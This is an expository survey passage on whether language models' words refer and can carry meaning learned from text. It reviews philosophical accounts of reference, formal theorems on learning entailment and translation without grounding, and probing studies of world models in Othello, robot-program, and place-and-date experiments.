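Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply to Mandelkern and Linzen as internalists, who hold that how a word refers depends on the mind of the person using it. They accept the causal account for a narrow class of words, including names and terms for natural kinds, and add a reason to favor it. Suppose a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, when he taught in Turin. If "Peano" in the model's output refers to nobody, the sentence is false only under the interpretations readers give it, and it would be strange to check the model's output for errors.

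Most words are not names, however. The history of "democracy" doesn't lead back to an object that somebody once pointed at. "Here" depends on where the speaker is, and "them" often depends on whom the speaker has in mind. A chatbot can write "Here is the recipe" and refer to the text below, but if it writes "It's raining here", there is no obvious place for "here" to refer to.

Baggio and Murphy also doubt that tokens have the right kind of history to refer to things. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and nobody uses "lessness" to talk about anything. This seems a minor problem, because a telegraph breaks names into dots and dashes, which don't refer to anything either, and the names still refer once the message is decoded.

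Baggio and Murphy's more basic claim is that people refer by using words with some intention, and words never refer on their own. An ant trail that happened to spell out Luke's message would give a reader the same data as the phone. They say the difference is that a reader of the phone assumes somebody meant something. But a reader who took the trail for a note from Luke would be mistaken, and it is hard to explain why without mentioning where the trail came from. So the history of the words seems to matter even if readers can't detect it.

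Baggio and Murphy conclude that neither models nor their words can refer. They suggest that we might still assess a chatbot's summary of research on electrons by treating the character the chatbot plays as a member of our linguistic community and taking "electron" to refer to electrons. So in practice, they would mark the same errors in the summary as Mandelkern and Linzen would.

### What feedback might add

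Patrick Butlin argued in *Sharing our concepts with machines* (2021) that chatbots can share our concepts but that models trained only on text can't. In Søgaard's account, a chatbot relies on what people tell it about particular parts of the world, and it can meet three requirements. It changes how it applies a concept when it learns that experts apply it differently, it treats separate uses of the concept as being about the same thing, and its internal states vary with that thing. Søgaard thinks that a base model can meet all three if the people who wrote its training text count as experts. For example, text by biologists will make a model less likely to treat whales as fish, even if no one talks to it.

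In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) give the most detailed account of this kind, adapting Harnad's symbol grounding problem to systems that compute with vectors. They argue that connecting a word to other words, to a database or even to stored images only connects one representation to another, and doesn't explain how any of them connects to a thing. They propose two conditions for a representation to connect to a thing.

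On one account, a model's word refers to a thing only if an internal state of the model carries information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. A text-only model has no direct contact with uranium, but people who have had such contact have written about it. Most people also know about uranium only from others.

A state represents something only if it has the function of carrying information about it, so that it can fail to do so. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't have that function, so when a stage machine produces smoke without a fire, the smoke isn't an error. Coelho Mollo and Millière take their notion of function from biology. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood and keeping animals alive. Similarly, a state in a model has the function of tracking a fact if training kept or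 strengthened the state because it tracked that fact.

Training on text prediction seems to give a model's states only the function of predicting tokens, but feedback can add the function of getting facts right. Suppose a model is asked for the boiling point of water at the top of Mont Blanc and gives two answers, 85°C and 100°C. Judges who care only about accuracy choose 85°C. If some internal state encodes how altitude affects boiling, training on that choice strengthens the state because it helps the model get the fact right. The state can have this function even if the model still makes mistakes, just as a heart with an irregular beat still has the function of pumping blood.

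One difficulty is that judges reward what they believe. If most of them think that water boils at 100 degrees everywhere, the same procedure strengthens the wrong answer. So the function of the strengthened states might be to track the judges' opinions instead of the boiling point. Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside general worries about exactly which content a state has, because they see their theory as a tool for scientific explanation. But the two descriptions lead to different predictions about behaviour when the judges are wrong. The case that the states' function is to track the world is stronger when the judges measure things or look them up.

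Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude from this account that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions, may have states whose only function is to get the matches right. In the robot system SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot to carry out, but the robot's successes and failures never change the language model, so the body adds nothing to what the model's words refer to. This argument doesn't apply to a model that learns from the results of its own movements.

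In the version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* published in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that language models can meet both conditions without images or a body. In a summary from the same year, they say their most straightforward argument is based on fine-tuning, and add more tentatively that text prediction may sometimes be enough, especially in domains with strict rules such as board games. They also think that a model's states might track features of the world that don't match any human concept. Søgaard lists them among those who grant reference only to chatbots, which doesn't fit their current view.

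### Identical copies and random starting points

Søgaard's main objection to the feedback account is that it would allow identical models to differ in whether they understand language, which he finds absurd. Suppose developers put a base model through feedback training, but it already performs so well that the training changes nothing. The base model and the chatbot then have the same parameters, yet on the feedback account only the chatbot's words refer. If people upload both models and others copy them, thousands of identical models will be in circulation, and only some will understand language.

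Coelho Mollo and Millière accept conclusions of this kind. They imagine an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to equal those of a trained chatbot. In their view, its states refer to nothing because no training selected them for anything, though brief training would begin to change that. They also consider a model that reaches the chatbot's parameters by luck through text prediction alone. Its states would have whatever reference text prediction can provide, but not the reference the chatbot gained from feedback.

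This is less absurd than Søgaard suggests. A perfect forgery of a banknote is physically identical to a real one but isn't money, because it came from the wrong press. Similarly, if reference depends on history, one model's words can refer to things while an identical model's words don't. But we would learn little about either model's abilities from this difference, since both would give the same answer to every question.

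Søgaard disputes the view that history alone fixes reference, pointing out that a model's random starting numbers affect the result of training, much as a climber who always walks uphill reaches a different peak depending on where they start. The training data and the people involved therefore don't fully determine the result. Two models might learn from the same sentence, "Benny slams the door", and one might connect "door" with slamming while the other connects it with Benny. The first seems to understand the word better, even though both have the same history.

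One reply Søgaard considers is that an externalist could count the random numbers as part of the history. Another is that the differences might not matter, because models with different starting points often end up with similar structures, though this defence of history then relies on facts about structure. He answers that the starting point can have large effects. In one of his studies, researchers estimated how much each training example had influenced two models that differed only in their starting numbers, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 2 to 4%.

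The argument works against anyone who thinks history explains what a model understands, but it is much less of a problem for Mandelkern and Linzen. They expect two people with the same history to have different ideas about Peano, and think both refer to him anyway.

Søgaard accepts both structure and history. He suggests that structure fixes the reference of colour words, while a chain of speakers fixes the reference of proper names. Structure can explain why "water" isn't a word for oxygen, and history can explain why a model's arrangement of city names is about cities and not about kettles with matching prices. The combined view still needs a rule for cases where the two conflict. Luke's beliefs about "Peano" fit Gödel, but the history of the name leads to Peano. History settles the reference there because "Peano" is a name, but that doesn't resolve conflicts over the many words that are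 neither names nor colour words.

### Disagreements about facts and about the word "refer"

Suppose a base model writes, "Elms lose their leaves in autumn." Søgaard would look at where "elm" lies among the model's other concepts. Mandelkern and Linzen would ask whether the model belongs to a community that uses the word for elms. Coelho Mollo and Millière would ask whether training selected some internal state for tracking elms. Baggio and Murphy would deny that the word refers. They could all agree on every detail of the model's training, activations and output and still disagree about whether "elms" refers to elms, because that disagreement would be about what "refer" should mean.

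Some of the other disagreements among the three accounts are about facts. Researchers can measure whether a model's geometry matches the world's closely enough to single out elms, and can alter that geometry to see whether the model relies on it. They can compare a model before and after feedback to test whether the states that became stronger track the facts or the judges' opinions. They can also check whether a model that invents a name represents a particular person.

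No such experiment will show whether a photocopied name refers to Shakespeare, or whether two identical models can differ in what their words are about. The answers depend on what we want a theory of reference to explain. Baggio and Murphy have a good practical reason to want such a theory, because people need to be able to call a chatbot's claims about Peano false. But people can do that by reading the output as ordinary English, as those on every side of the debate already do.

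The structural account makes the clearest prediction of the three about what a model could learn to do. If a model's concepts are arranged like the things they stand for, a few labelled examples should be enough to connect many of its words to objects, as with the octopus that learned its colour words partly on land. The causal account makes no such prediction, because someone who has only read the word "elm" may refer to elms as successfully as any botanist and still be unable to recognise one.

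## What has been proved about learning meaning from text

Part of the argument over the octopus is about what any learner could work out from text, however capable it was and however much text it had. Researchers have tried to settle this part with proofs. A proof needs an exact definition of meaning and exact assumptions about what the learner receives and what counts as success. Because these vary widely between theorems, a result that seems to settle whether language models can learn meaning often covers something narrower.

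### Assertions and a hidden limit

Bender and Koller conceded that unit tests might reveal something about what Java code does. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied how much a learner could get from any number of such tests. In their model, the meaning of an expression is its value at a given place in a text. In "2 + 6 + 4", for example, the value of "2 + 6" is 8. The learner never sees these values and can only test whether two expressions have the same value in the same place, which is the kind of information given by a line like `assert 2 + 6 == 8`. After a finite number of tests, it must give each expression a label. A second program, which can't run tests, then has to determine from two labels and the surrounding text whether the expressions have the same value there.

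If every expression has one value wherever it can appear, the learner can always succeed. The proof gives a procedure in which the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each has the same value as the expression to be labeled, and uses the position of the first match as the label. If the search for "2 + 2" stops at "4", so does the search for "1 + 3", and the two expressions get the same label. The search always ends because it will reach the expression itself if nothing matches earlier.

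This method would be far too slow in practice, and it only groups expressions that have equal values. It doesn't connect the group containing "4" with four of anything. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues extend the result to entailment and other relations, but this requires much larger labels.

In most languages, an expression's value can depend on where it appears. A variable can have different values in different programs, and a pronoun can refer to different things in different sentences. To show that this can prevent the learner from working out meaning, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues constructed a family of languages in which short programs check whether a number n is less than M. M is the same throughout a language, but no program reveals it. One of the languages has no limit, so the check is always true. The learner can pick any n and ask whether the result of the check equals "True".

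Suppose the learner has tested values up to 100 and the answer was always yes. It would get the same answers whether there is no limit or M is 101, so it must produce the same labels in both cases. But for n = 101, the check is true if there is no limit and false if M is 101, so the second program's result for n = 101 is wrong in one of the two languages. Testing values up to a million leaves the same problem at 1,000,001, and a learner that never stops testing never produces a label.

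The proof depends on numbers having no upper bound. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues point out in a footnote that if n has a maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly testing the middle of the range and discarding half. With a maximum of one million, this takes about 20 questions. Their definition of success also allows no mistakes, so a learner that is right about every n up to a million still fails if it is wrong about a larger one.

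Text also probably isn't the problem here. Someone who could run the programs but not look up M would see "True" on the screen for every n up to 100, and would know no more than the learner. Both lack the value of M, which Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues compare to a cryptographic key. The researchers make no strong claims about English, though they expect it to be harder than code, if anything.

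Their appendix contains a result that may be closer to real corpora, which people with conflicting beliefs have written. Suppose a corpus has two authors, and a sentence counts as true if at least one of them believes it. The corpus includes the claim that sentences A and B have the same truth value, because at least one author thinks they do. If both authors reject both sentences, the claim is correct for the corpus as a whole. But if one author rejects both and the other accepts only B, the first author will still make the claim, although B now counts as true and A doesn't. The learner sees the same claim in both cases, so it can't tell from such claims, however many it sees, whether A and B are equivalent. However, the result doesn't account for how often each claim appears, and language models learn from frequencies.

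### Entailment from what people don't bother to say

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) reach a more positive result, which depends on frequencies, in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. Like Montague, they treat the meaning of a sentence as the set of situations in which it is true, so a sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every situation where x is true.

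Their idea is that people seldom say what their listeners already know. Someone who has just said "Both my sisters are dentists" is unlikely to add "I have a sister." The speakers in the theorem follow a simplified version of the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, so they try to be informative without wasting words. After saying x, such a speaker says y with a probability proportional to

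exp(information that y adds − cost of saying y).

If x entails y, then y adds no information, and only its cost matters. The speaker's chance of saying y, relative to the chance of stopping, is therefore the same after every sentence that entails y. One sentence that certainly entails y is y itself, which gives a test that uses nothing but probabilities. According to the theorem, x entails y if and only if

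p(x, then y) / p(x, then end) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then end).

For instance, suppose that after "Both my sisters are dentists" speakers stop 20% of the time and say "I have a sister" 0.1% of the time, so the ratio of continuing to stopping is 0.005. After "I have a sister" they stop 30% of the time and repeat the sentence 0.15% of the time. That ratio is also 0.005, so the first sentence entails the second. If speakers instead followed "Both my sisters are dentists" with "We all live in Oslo" 4% of the time, the ratio would be 0.2. This is far above the ratio for saying "We all live in Oslo" twice in a row, so the sentence about dentists doesn't entail it.

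The "only if" half is sound, but the "if" half needed a correction. According to an erratum, the two ratios can also match when y nearly contradicts x. The test averages over situations, so presumably a few situations where y would be very informative can offset many where it would be false.

The theorem assumes a model that has learned every probability exactly. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimated how much text it would take to get good enough probabilities by counting sentences. For sentences of four words, it takes about 10 billion training sentences, roughly the amount GPT-3 was trained on. For ten words it takes about 10¹⁷, because each extra word multiplies the requirement by 21. A neural network may need far less, since it can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen. But people hardly ever say the same sentence twice in a row, so training does little to correct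 a network's errors on the right-hand side of the equation.

The test worked on models trained on a very small artificial language. The language had three possible situations and seven utterances, one for each non-empty set of situations, and simulated speakers produced up to 10 million texts. Even a simple model that predicts each utterance from the previous two gave scores much closer to equality for entailed pairs than for other pairs, and it did better than raw counts.

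Real people don't talk like these simulated speakers, so Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also proved a more general result. A test for entailment exists for any kind of speaker, as long as any two assignments of meanings that differ in which sentences entail which also give at least one text different probabilities. This condition is weak, since what sentences mean surely affects what people say. But the proof doesn't construct the test or show whether any program could carry it out.

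### Real models and the reversed test

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the test to 12 language models, from a small GPT-2 to Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. They used four large collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. They scored each pair by subtracting the logarithm of the right-hand ratio from the logarithm of the left-hand one. The theory predicts a score near zero for entailed pairs and higher scores for most others.

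They found that entailed pairs instead tended to have higher scores than the rest, so the test did better than chance once they flipped its sign. The flipped test was far from perfect, but it worked better on models that predicted text better. For one model with copies saved throughout training, the test's performance on three of the four collections rose sharply after about a billion tokens.

The likely reason is that people repeat themselves much more than the theory assumes. Merrill, Wu and colleagues took six-sentence passages from books, news, reviews and other sources, and checked how often the first five sentences entailed the sixth. After removing errors by hand, they found rates between 0.24% for Wikipedia and 1.88% for a collection of news stories. They estimated a rate of at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, for a speaker who avoids redundancy. About 44% of the entailed sentences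 were repetitions, as when a reviewer complains about the lemon in a beer and then insists that it was a lemon and not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions.

Repeating the first sentence several times before applying the test did not restore the original direction, though it should have if the test flipped because speakers repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. The repetitions made the test more accurate, but so did blank spaces in their place, so the improvement probably came from the extra computation steps. A more promising idea is that an explanation makes its conclusion easier to take in, which reduces the effort of stating the conclusion. This could flip the test, but it doesn't yet fully explain why the original direction worked better for pairs like "I saw James" and "I saw James or Olivia".

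Shared words may explain some of these results, but they can't explain all of them. A sentence that follows from a text often reuses its words, and language models tend to give words they have just read a high probability. Merrill, Wu and colleagues checked that sentence length didn't account for their results, but that doesn't rule out shared words. However, given "Olivia saw Mia", the flipped test also tended to favour "Mia was seen" over "Olivia was seen", even though each reuses one name. So models seem to pick up traces of entailment from the sentences that people put together, but the trace in most of the data isn't the one the theorem describes.

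### "Every" and the infinite list

Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Limits for learning with Language Models* that models can't learn entailment, because they can't learn the word "every". Entailment depends on "every" because x entails y only if *every* situation that makes x true makes y true.

They define the meaning of "Every object is blue" as the set of lists that make it true, such as "object 1 is blue, object 2 is blue". The set includes infinite lists because there is no limit to how many objects "every" can cover. A model has learned the meaning if, after a finite amount of training, it gives every list in the set a probability above some threshold and gives no other list a probability above it. They prove that no model can do this if either of two assumptions holds.

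One assumption is that the probability of a list keeps falling as the list gets longer. A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its parts. Even if it assigns a 99% probability at each step to the next object being blue, the probability of an all-blue list is 0.37 for 100 objects and 0.00004 for 1,000. A long enough all-blue list will therefore fall below any threshold.

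The other assumption is that the model starts out assigning every possible rule the same probability. After 100 blue objects, it therefore assigns ten more blue objects the same probability as each of the other 1,023 possible sequences of blue and not blue.

Asher and colleagues extend the result well beyond "every". Under their assumptions, a model can learn a condition if the first few objects in the list settle whether it holds, as with "The first three objects are blue." It can't learn "Every object is blue", because a single red object can refute the sentence but no beginning of the list can confirm it. It also can't learn "Some object is blue", because a single blue object can confirm the sentence but no beginning of the list can refute it.

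The threshold is an odd test of understanding. A list of 1,000 blue objects is improbable because any particular long text is, even one written by somebody who understands "every." To answer "Is everything blue?", a model must give "yes" a high probability when the list has no exceptions, and that probability doesn't have to fall as the list gets longer.

The second assumption seems too strong because it would also prevent people from learning what "every" means. Everyone has met only a finite number of objects, so a child with no preference for simple rules could never learn it from examples. Asher and colleagues deny that this is just the old philosophical problem of induction, since they also derive a finite length beyond which a given model fails. But that result rests on the same assumptions. They say they don't know what happens under different assumptions about learning, and that they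 haven't considered built-in restrictions on what words like "every" can mean.

Their experiments are small. BERT, tested on ten lists of two objects, accepted the five in which everything had the same colour but failed to reject any of the other five. RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, rejected only 4 of 53 lists with an exception, and none that had five or more objects. Both models predate GPT-3, and the difficulty of infinite lists can hardly explain a failure on five objects.

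### Translation without a dictionary

Translation can test whether the patterns in a language are distinctive enough to identify its words. The question arises in research on sperm whales, where no translated sentences exist. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) define a correct translation as the one that a hypothetical bilingual would give, such as a mermaid fluent in both English and whale. A translator's error is the share of texts for which its translation differs from the bilingual's.

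The learner gets texts in the unknown language and a way to judge how plausible a piece of English is, such as a language model. For example, GPT-3 gave "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father". The learner picks the candidate translator whose translations are the most plausible overall.

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with Welsh. The English sentences are "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and "herring eat mysidacea" (tiny shrimp-like animals). The Welsh sentences are "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". "Bwytaodd" is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" probably means "sharks", because each is the only word in its language that occurs twice in one sentence. "Eog" occurs with "siarc", so it should be "salmon", which leaves "herring"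 for "bennog".

This doesn't work without "bwytaodd siarc siarc". The other two sentences describe a chain in which one animal eats a second and the second eats a third. The chain could equally be sharks, salmon and herring or salmon, herring and mysidacea, and rereading the two sentences wouldn't show which.

The first theorem covers languages of this kind, in which sentences state which things are related. With a probability of at least 99%, the error is at most a constant times

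log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m).

Here n is the number of things that English has names for, r is how many of them the unknown language has names for, and d is the average number of relations each thing has in English. α measures how much the two languages agree in what they say about the world, and is 1 if they agree completely. m is the number of sentences in the unknown language. More sentences shrink only the second part. The first part is the ambiguity that remains in the Welsh example without the cannibal shark, and it shrinks only if the language describes more relations or the agreement improves. If α is halved, four times as many relations are needed to compensate.

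A second theorem assumes no structure in the language. It relies on some texts being nonsense in any language, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow." If a tenth of all possible texts are nonsense, a translator that gets half its texts wrong has about a 5% chance of producing nonsense on each text. After 270 texts, only about one in a million such translators would have produced no nonsense. The amount of text required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate translators, much as it does when the learner has correct translations.

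Goldwasser and colleagues checked both theorems on synthetic languages and describe their work as a first step. They assume that the correct translator is among the candidates, and finding the best candidate could take an impractical amount of computation. The bigger limitation for the question of meaning is that the learner links one language to another. An English speaker can use the translation to find out what a whale is talking about, but it gives a text-only model only more text.

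### A ceiling on recovering what a speaker meant

Cheng and Cotterell ask how often someone can recover a speaker's intended meaning M from the utterance U alone. They measure uncertainty by entropy, written H and counted in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. H(M|U) is the average uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the utterance. H(M|U,C) is what remains if the listener also has the context C. The difference between the two is what context contributes beyond the utterance, written I(M;C|U), so

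H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U).

Suppose "Have you got it?" is equally likely to be about a key or a ticket, and the situation always makes clear which. Then H(M|U) is 1 bit and H(M|U,C) is 0, because context resolves all the uncertainty. Cheng and Cotterell assume that people usually understand each other, so H(M|U,C) is generally small and context resolves most of the uncertainty.

To get from uncertainty to a limit on accuracy, they use a standard result called Fano's inequality. Imagine that a listener guesses the meaning and is wrong with probability e, and that somebody then has to tell them the right answer. The first step is to say whether the guess was right, which takes H₂(e) bits on average, where H₂ is the entropy of a yes-or-no question. If the guess was wrong, the second step is to say which of the other meanings was right. With k possible meanings, this takes at most log₂(k −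 1) bits. Together the two steps must remove all the remaining uncertainty, so

H(M|U) ≤ H₂(e) + e log₂(k − 1).

With 12 meanings, log₂ 11 is about 3.46. If 1 bit of uncertainty remains, the smallest error that satisfies the inequality is about 0.13, because H₂(0.13) is about 0.55 and 0.13 × 3.46 is about 0.45. Accuracy therefore can't exceed about 0.87. A model can't get more information about the meaning from the utterance than the utterance contains, so this limit applies to any model, however much text it has learned from.

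The ceiling can be much higher than any achievable accuracy. If the remaining bit always comes from two equally likely meanings, as with the key and the ticket, the best possible accuracy is 0.5. An accuracy of 0.87 would require a listener who is usually almost certain and, when wrong, has no idea which of the other 11 meanings is right.

Cheng and Cotterell tested this on Mandarin, where speakers can drop a pronoun that is clear from the situation. The literal equivalent of "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?" From an existing dataset of about 2.15 million short television subtitles, they kept the 904,996 that had exactly one pronoun, spoken or dropped. It was dropped in 20.3% of them. They then trained small networks to predict, from the activations of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, which of 12 pronouns the speaker meant. Three were language models and three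 were vision-language models, but all six received only text in this test. A baseline that copies the pronoun when it is there and otherwise guesses "I" was right 85% of the time. The models did little better, and all stayed below the ceiling, which the paper gives as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another.

Cheng and Cotterell seem to have calculated that ceiling as if an utterance were only one of the 12 pronouns or a gap. On that definition, no model can beat the baseline, because the gap looks the same in every sentence. But the models read whole sentences, and the other words can help. For example, "Am exhausted" is more likely to be about the speaker than "have chewing gum?" The true ceiling for whole sentences could therefore be higher than 0.94, so we can't tell from the experiment how close the models came to it.

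The second test used a game in which a speaker describes one of three coloured chips and a listener has to pick it out. Cheng and Cotterell kept the 38,975 rounds in which the listener succeeded. They had models estimate the colour from the description alone, and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.2 of the right colour on scales from 0 to 1. They calculated a ceiling of 0.70, and every model scored below it.

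Proving this ceiling for colours takes an extra step, because colours vary continuously. Cheng and Cotterell choose reference points at least 0.4 apart and argue that an estimate within 0.2 of the right colour always identifies the reference point nearest to that colour. This holds when the right colour is a reference point, but not in general. On a line with reference points at 0, 0.4 and 0.8, suppose speakers always mean either 0.19 or 0.21. Someone who always guesses 0.2 is always close enough, but can't tell whether the nearest reference point is 0 or 0.4. So the proof of the continuous version has a gap, and 0.70 is better read as an estimate than as a proven limit. The version for a finite number of meanings isn't affected.

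Even that version says little about how models normally work, because it covers a single utterance without its context. Cheng and Cotterell count everything except the current utterance as context, including the earlier conversation. A model that reads a whole scene has the earlier lines too. If T is the part of the context that is in the text and R is the rest, then

I(M;C|U) = I(M;T|U) + I(M;R|U,T).

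Only the last term is out of reach for a text-only model, and Cheng and Cotterell didn't measure it. In the example with 12 meanings, if the earlier lines supply 0.8 of the missing bit and nothing else is ambiguous, the remaining uncertainty is 0.2 bits and the ceiling rises from 0.87 to about 0.98.

Cheng and Cotterell also treat their result as a limit on learning, reasoning that a system can't learn what it can't represent. But a model that can't recover the meaning of one utterance may still have learned what people can mean. For example, it could have learned exactly how all 12 Mandarin pronouns work and have no way to determine which one a speaker left out.

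### Why the theorems are compatible

The positive and negative results can all be true of the same language because a learner can know which sentences entail which others without knowing which are true. For example, a learner that never discovers the hidden limit M can still know that if 100 is less than M, then 99 is too. It can make the same inference for any pair of numbers, and so get every entailment between such sentences right.

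The same is true of what speakers intend. "She has the tickets" entails "Somebody has the tickets" whoever "she" is. An ideal model of informative speakers could encode that entailment without any information about which woman the speaker meant, so the ceiling applies only to identifying her.

The results on "every" can also be reconciled, because they start from different assumptions. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen's theorem covers all entailments, including those that depend on "every", which Asher and colleagues claim to have proved unlearnable. The theorem assumes an ideal model that already has the right probability for every text, and it doesn't show that any amount of training would produce such a model. Asher and colleagues assume a finite amount of text and a learner with no useful preferences. Such a learner may have no way of extracting from a sample all the information that a language's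 probabilities contain.

Goldwasser and colleagues get a positive result from a finite sample because their learner chooses from a limited set of translators and has information about what is plausible in English. Without these, it would be in the same position as the learner who has to decide whether "ba" or "du" means rain. None of the proofs shows which helpful assumptions a trained network makes.

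## Whether models track the situations that text describes

Researchers can look inside a network to find out what it has learned. Suppose a story reads, "Priya put the keys in the drawer. Later she moved them to her coat." A reader knows that the keys are now in the coat, even if the next sentence doesn't mention them. A model trained only to predict text may or may not keep track of where they are. Most experiments on this use board games, simple programs or street maps instead of stories, because a computer can then work out the true situation after every word.

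### Decodable, used and coherent representations

A representation of where the keys are is decodable if a probe can read their location from the model's activations. The model uses the representation if it affects what the model writes. For example, editing the activations to represent the keys as back in the drawer might make the model continue with Priya opening the drawer. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation "inert" in a given context if it has no causal effect on the model's response there. An inert representation can still be decodable.

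A model's representations are coherent if they fit together as a description of one world. The model should treat two stories alike if they leave the keys in the same place, even if the wording differs, and distinguish them from stories that leave the keys somewhere else. A model can use its representations and still fail this test, for instance by placing the keys in the coat for one telling of the events and in the drawer for another.

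### The board inside an Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs that may have flipped many times.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3, D3", and the model had to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or told it there was a board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorized games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that opened at C5, one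 of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained small neural networks, called probes, to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters, and it got 26% wrong, so most of the information came from what the model had learned. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, never had an error rate below 20%.

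Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why. The model represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. When they trained linear probes on this distinction, the best one classified 99.6% of the squares correctly. This is stronger evidence about the model, because a linear probe can compute very little itself.

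To test whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues edited its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions then had an average of 0.12 errors per board when compared with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones. The predictions from before the edit would have had 2.68. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce, which the model can't have learned about from examples. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, and could also "erase" a disc this way.

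So the Othello board can be decoded from the model, and the model uses it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board. But Othello transcripts are much simpler than ordinary text. They have a vocabulary of 60 words, and every move in these training games was legal.

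### What the probe learns by itself

A probe may succeed because of what it learned in its own training. If a model's activations contained only a list of the moves so far, a powerful enough probe could learn to compute the board from them. Jin and Rinard (2023) designed a control for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*.

They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around a grid with obstacles. The programs use five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. Before each program, the text gave five examples of the grid before and after the program runs, so the model had something like the unit tests in the debate over Java. The text never described the grid between commands. When the trained model was given new examples, 92.4% of the programs it wrote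 produced the right results.

As the model wrote each program, probes predicted the robot's current position, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it. A linear probe reached 63.2% and the most powerful probe 82.3% on a score that combines the three accuracies. In the second half of training, these scores and the model's ability to write correct programs rose closely together.

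For the control, Jin and Rinard swapped the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right", worked out where the robot would then have gone, and trained new probes to read these positions and directions from the original activations. The new probes did worse than the old ones. If the activations contained only a list of commands, both sets of probes should have done equally well, since the swapped commands are no harder to carry out.

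| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Most powerful | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The difference is evidence that the activations contain some information about the robot's actual position. But it's small for the most powerful probe, which scored 82.3% for the real meanings and 76.1% for meanings the model had never encountered. Without the control, the 82.3% would have looked like much stronger evidence. However, the control may understate what the model represents. Where there are no obstacles, swapping left and right only mirrors the robot's path, so a probe might compute the mirrored position from a representation of the real one.

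Jin and Rinard's experiment shows that the robot's situation can be partly decoded from the model's activations. It doesn't directly show that the model uses this information, because they didn't edit the robot's position in the activations and check whether the program changed. The link between decodability and the model's success at writing programs suggests that it might.

### Stories, places and dates

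In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas tested something closer to following a story. They took two language models already trained on ordinary text, trained them further on texts about changing situations, and found that they could decode the current state of the things described from the models' activations. A different team, Li and colleagues, summarizes the result as evidence that the activations contain this information "at least weakly". The extra training makes it harder to tell how much the models had learned from ordinary text.

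Following a story also means storing facts before they are needed. The location of Priya's keys may not affect the next word, but it may affect a word two sentences later. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained small models on simple children's stories. For some of the models, they blocked the part of the training signal that rewards computing something now to help with a later word. The average penalty was 3.29 for these models and 2.53 for the ordinary ones, so the ordinary models evidently prepared for later words. Probes for grammatical features such as parts of speech worked about equally well in both kinds of model, which suggests that the blocked models lacked something other than simple grammar. The experiment doesn't show whether the missing information was about characters and objects.

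Other researchers have looked in models for facts that stay the same across texts. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of about 40,000 places through the Llama 2 base models. They trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of its name. For the largest model, the probe explained 91% of the variation in location among places it hadn't been trained on. Probes for dates explained 84% of the variation in when historical figures died and 89% in when songs, films and books came out. The probe for places within New York City, many of them obscure, explained only 36%. *More than Correlation* (2023) also reports decoding the coordinates of cities from two other language models.

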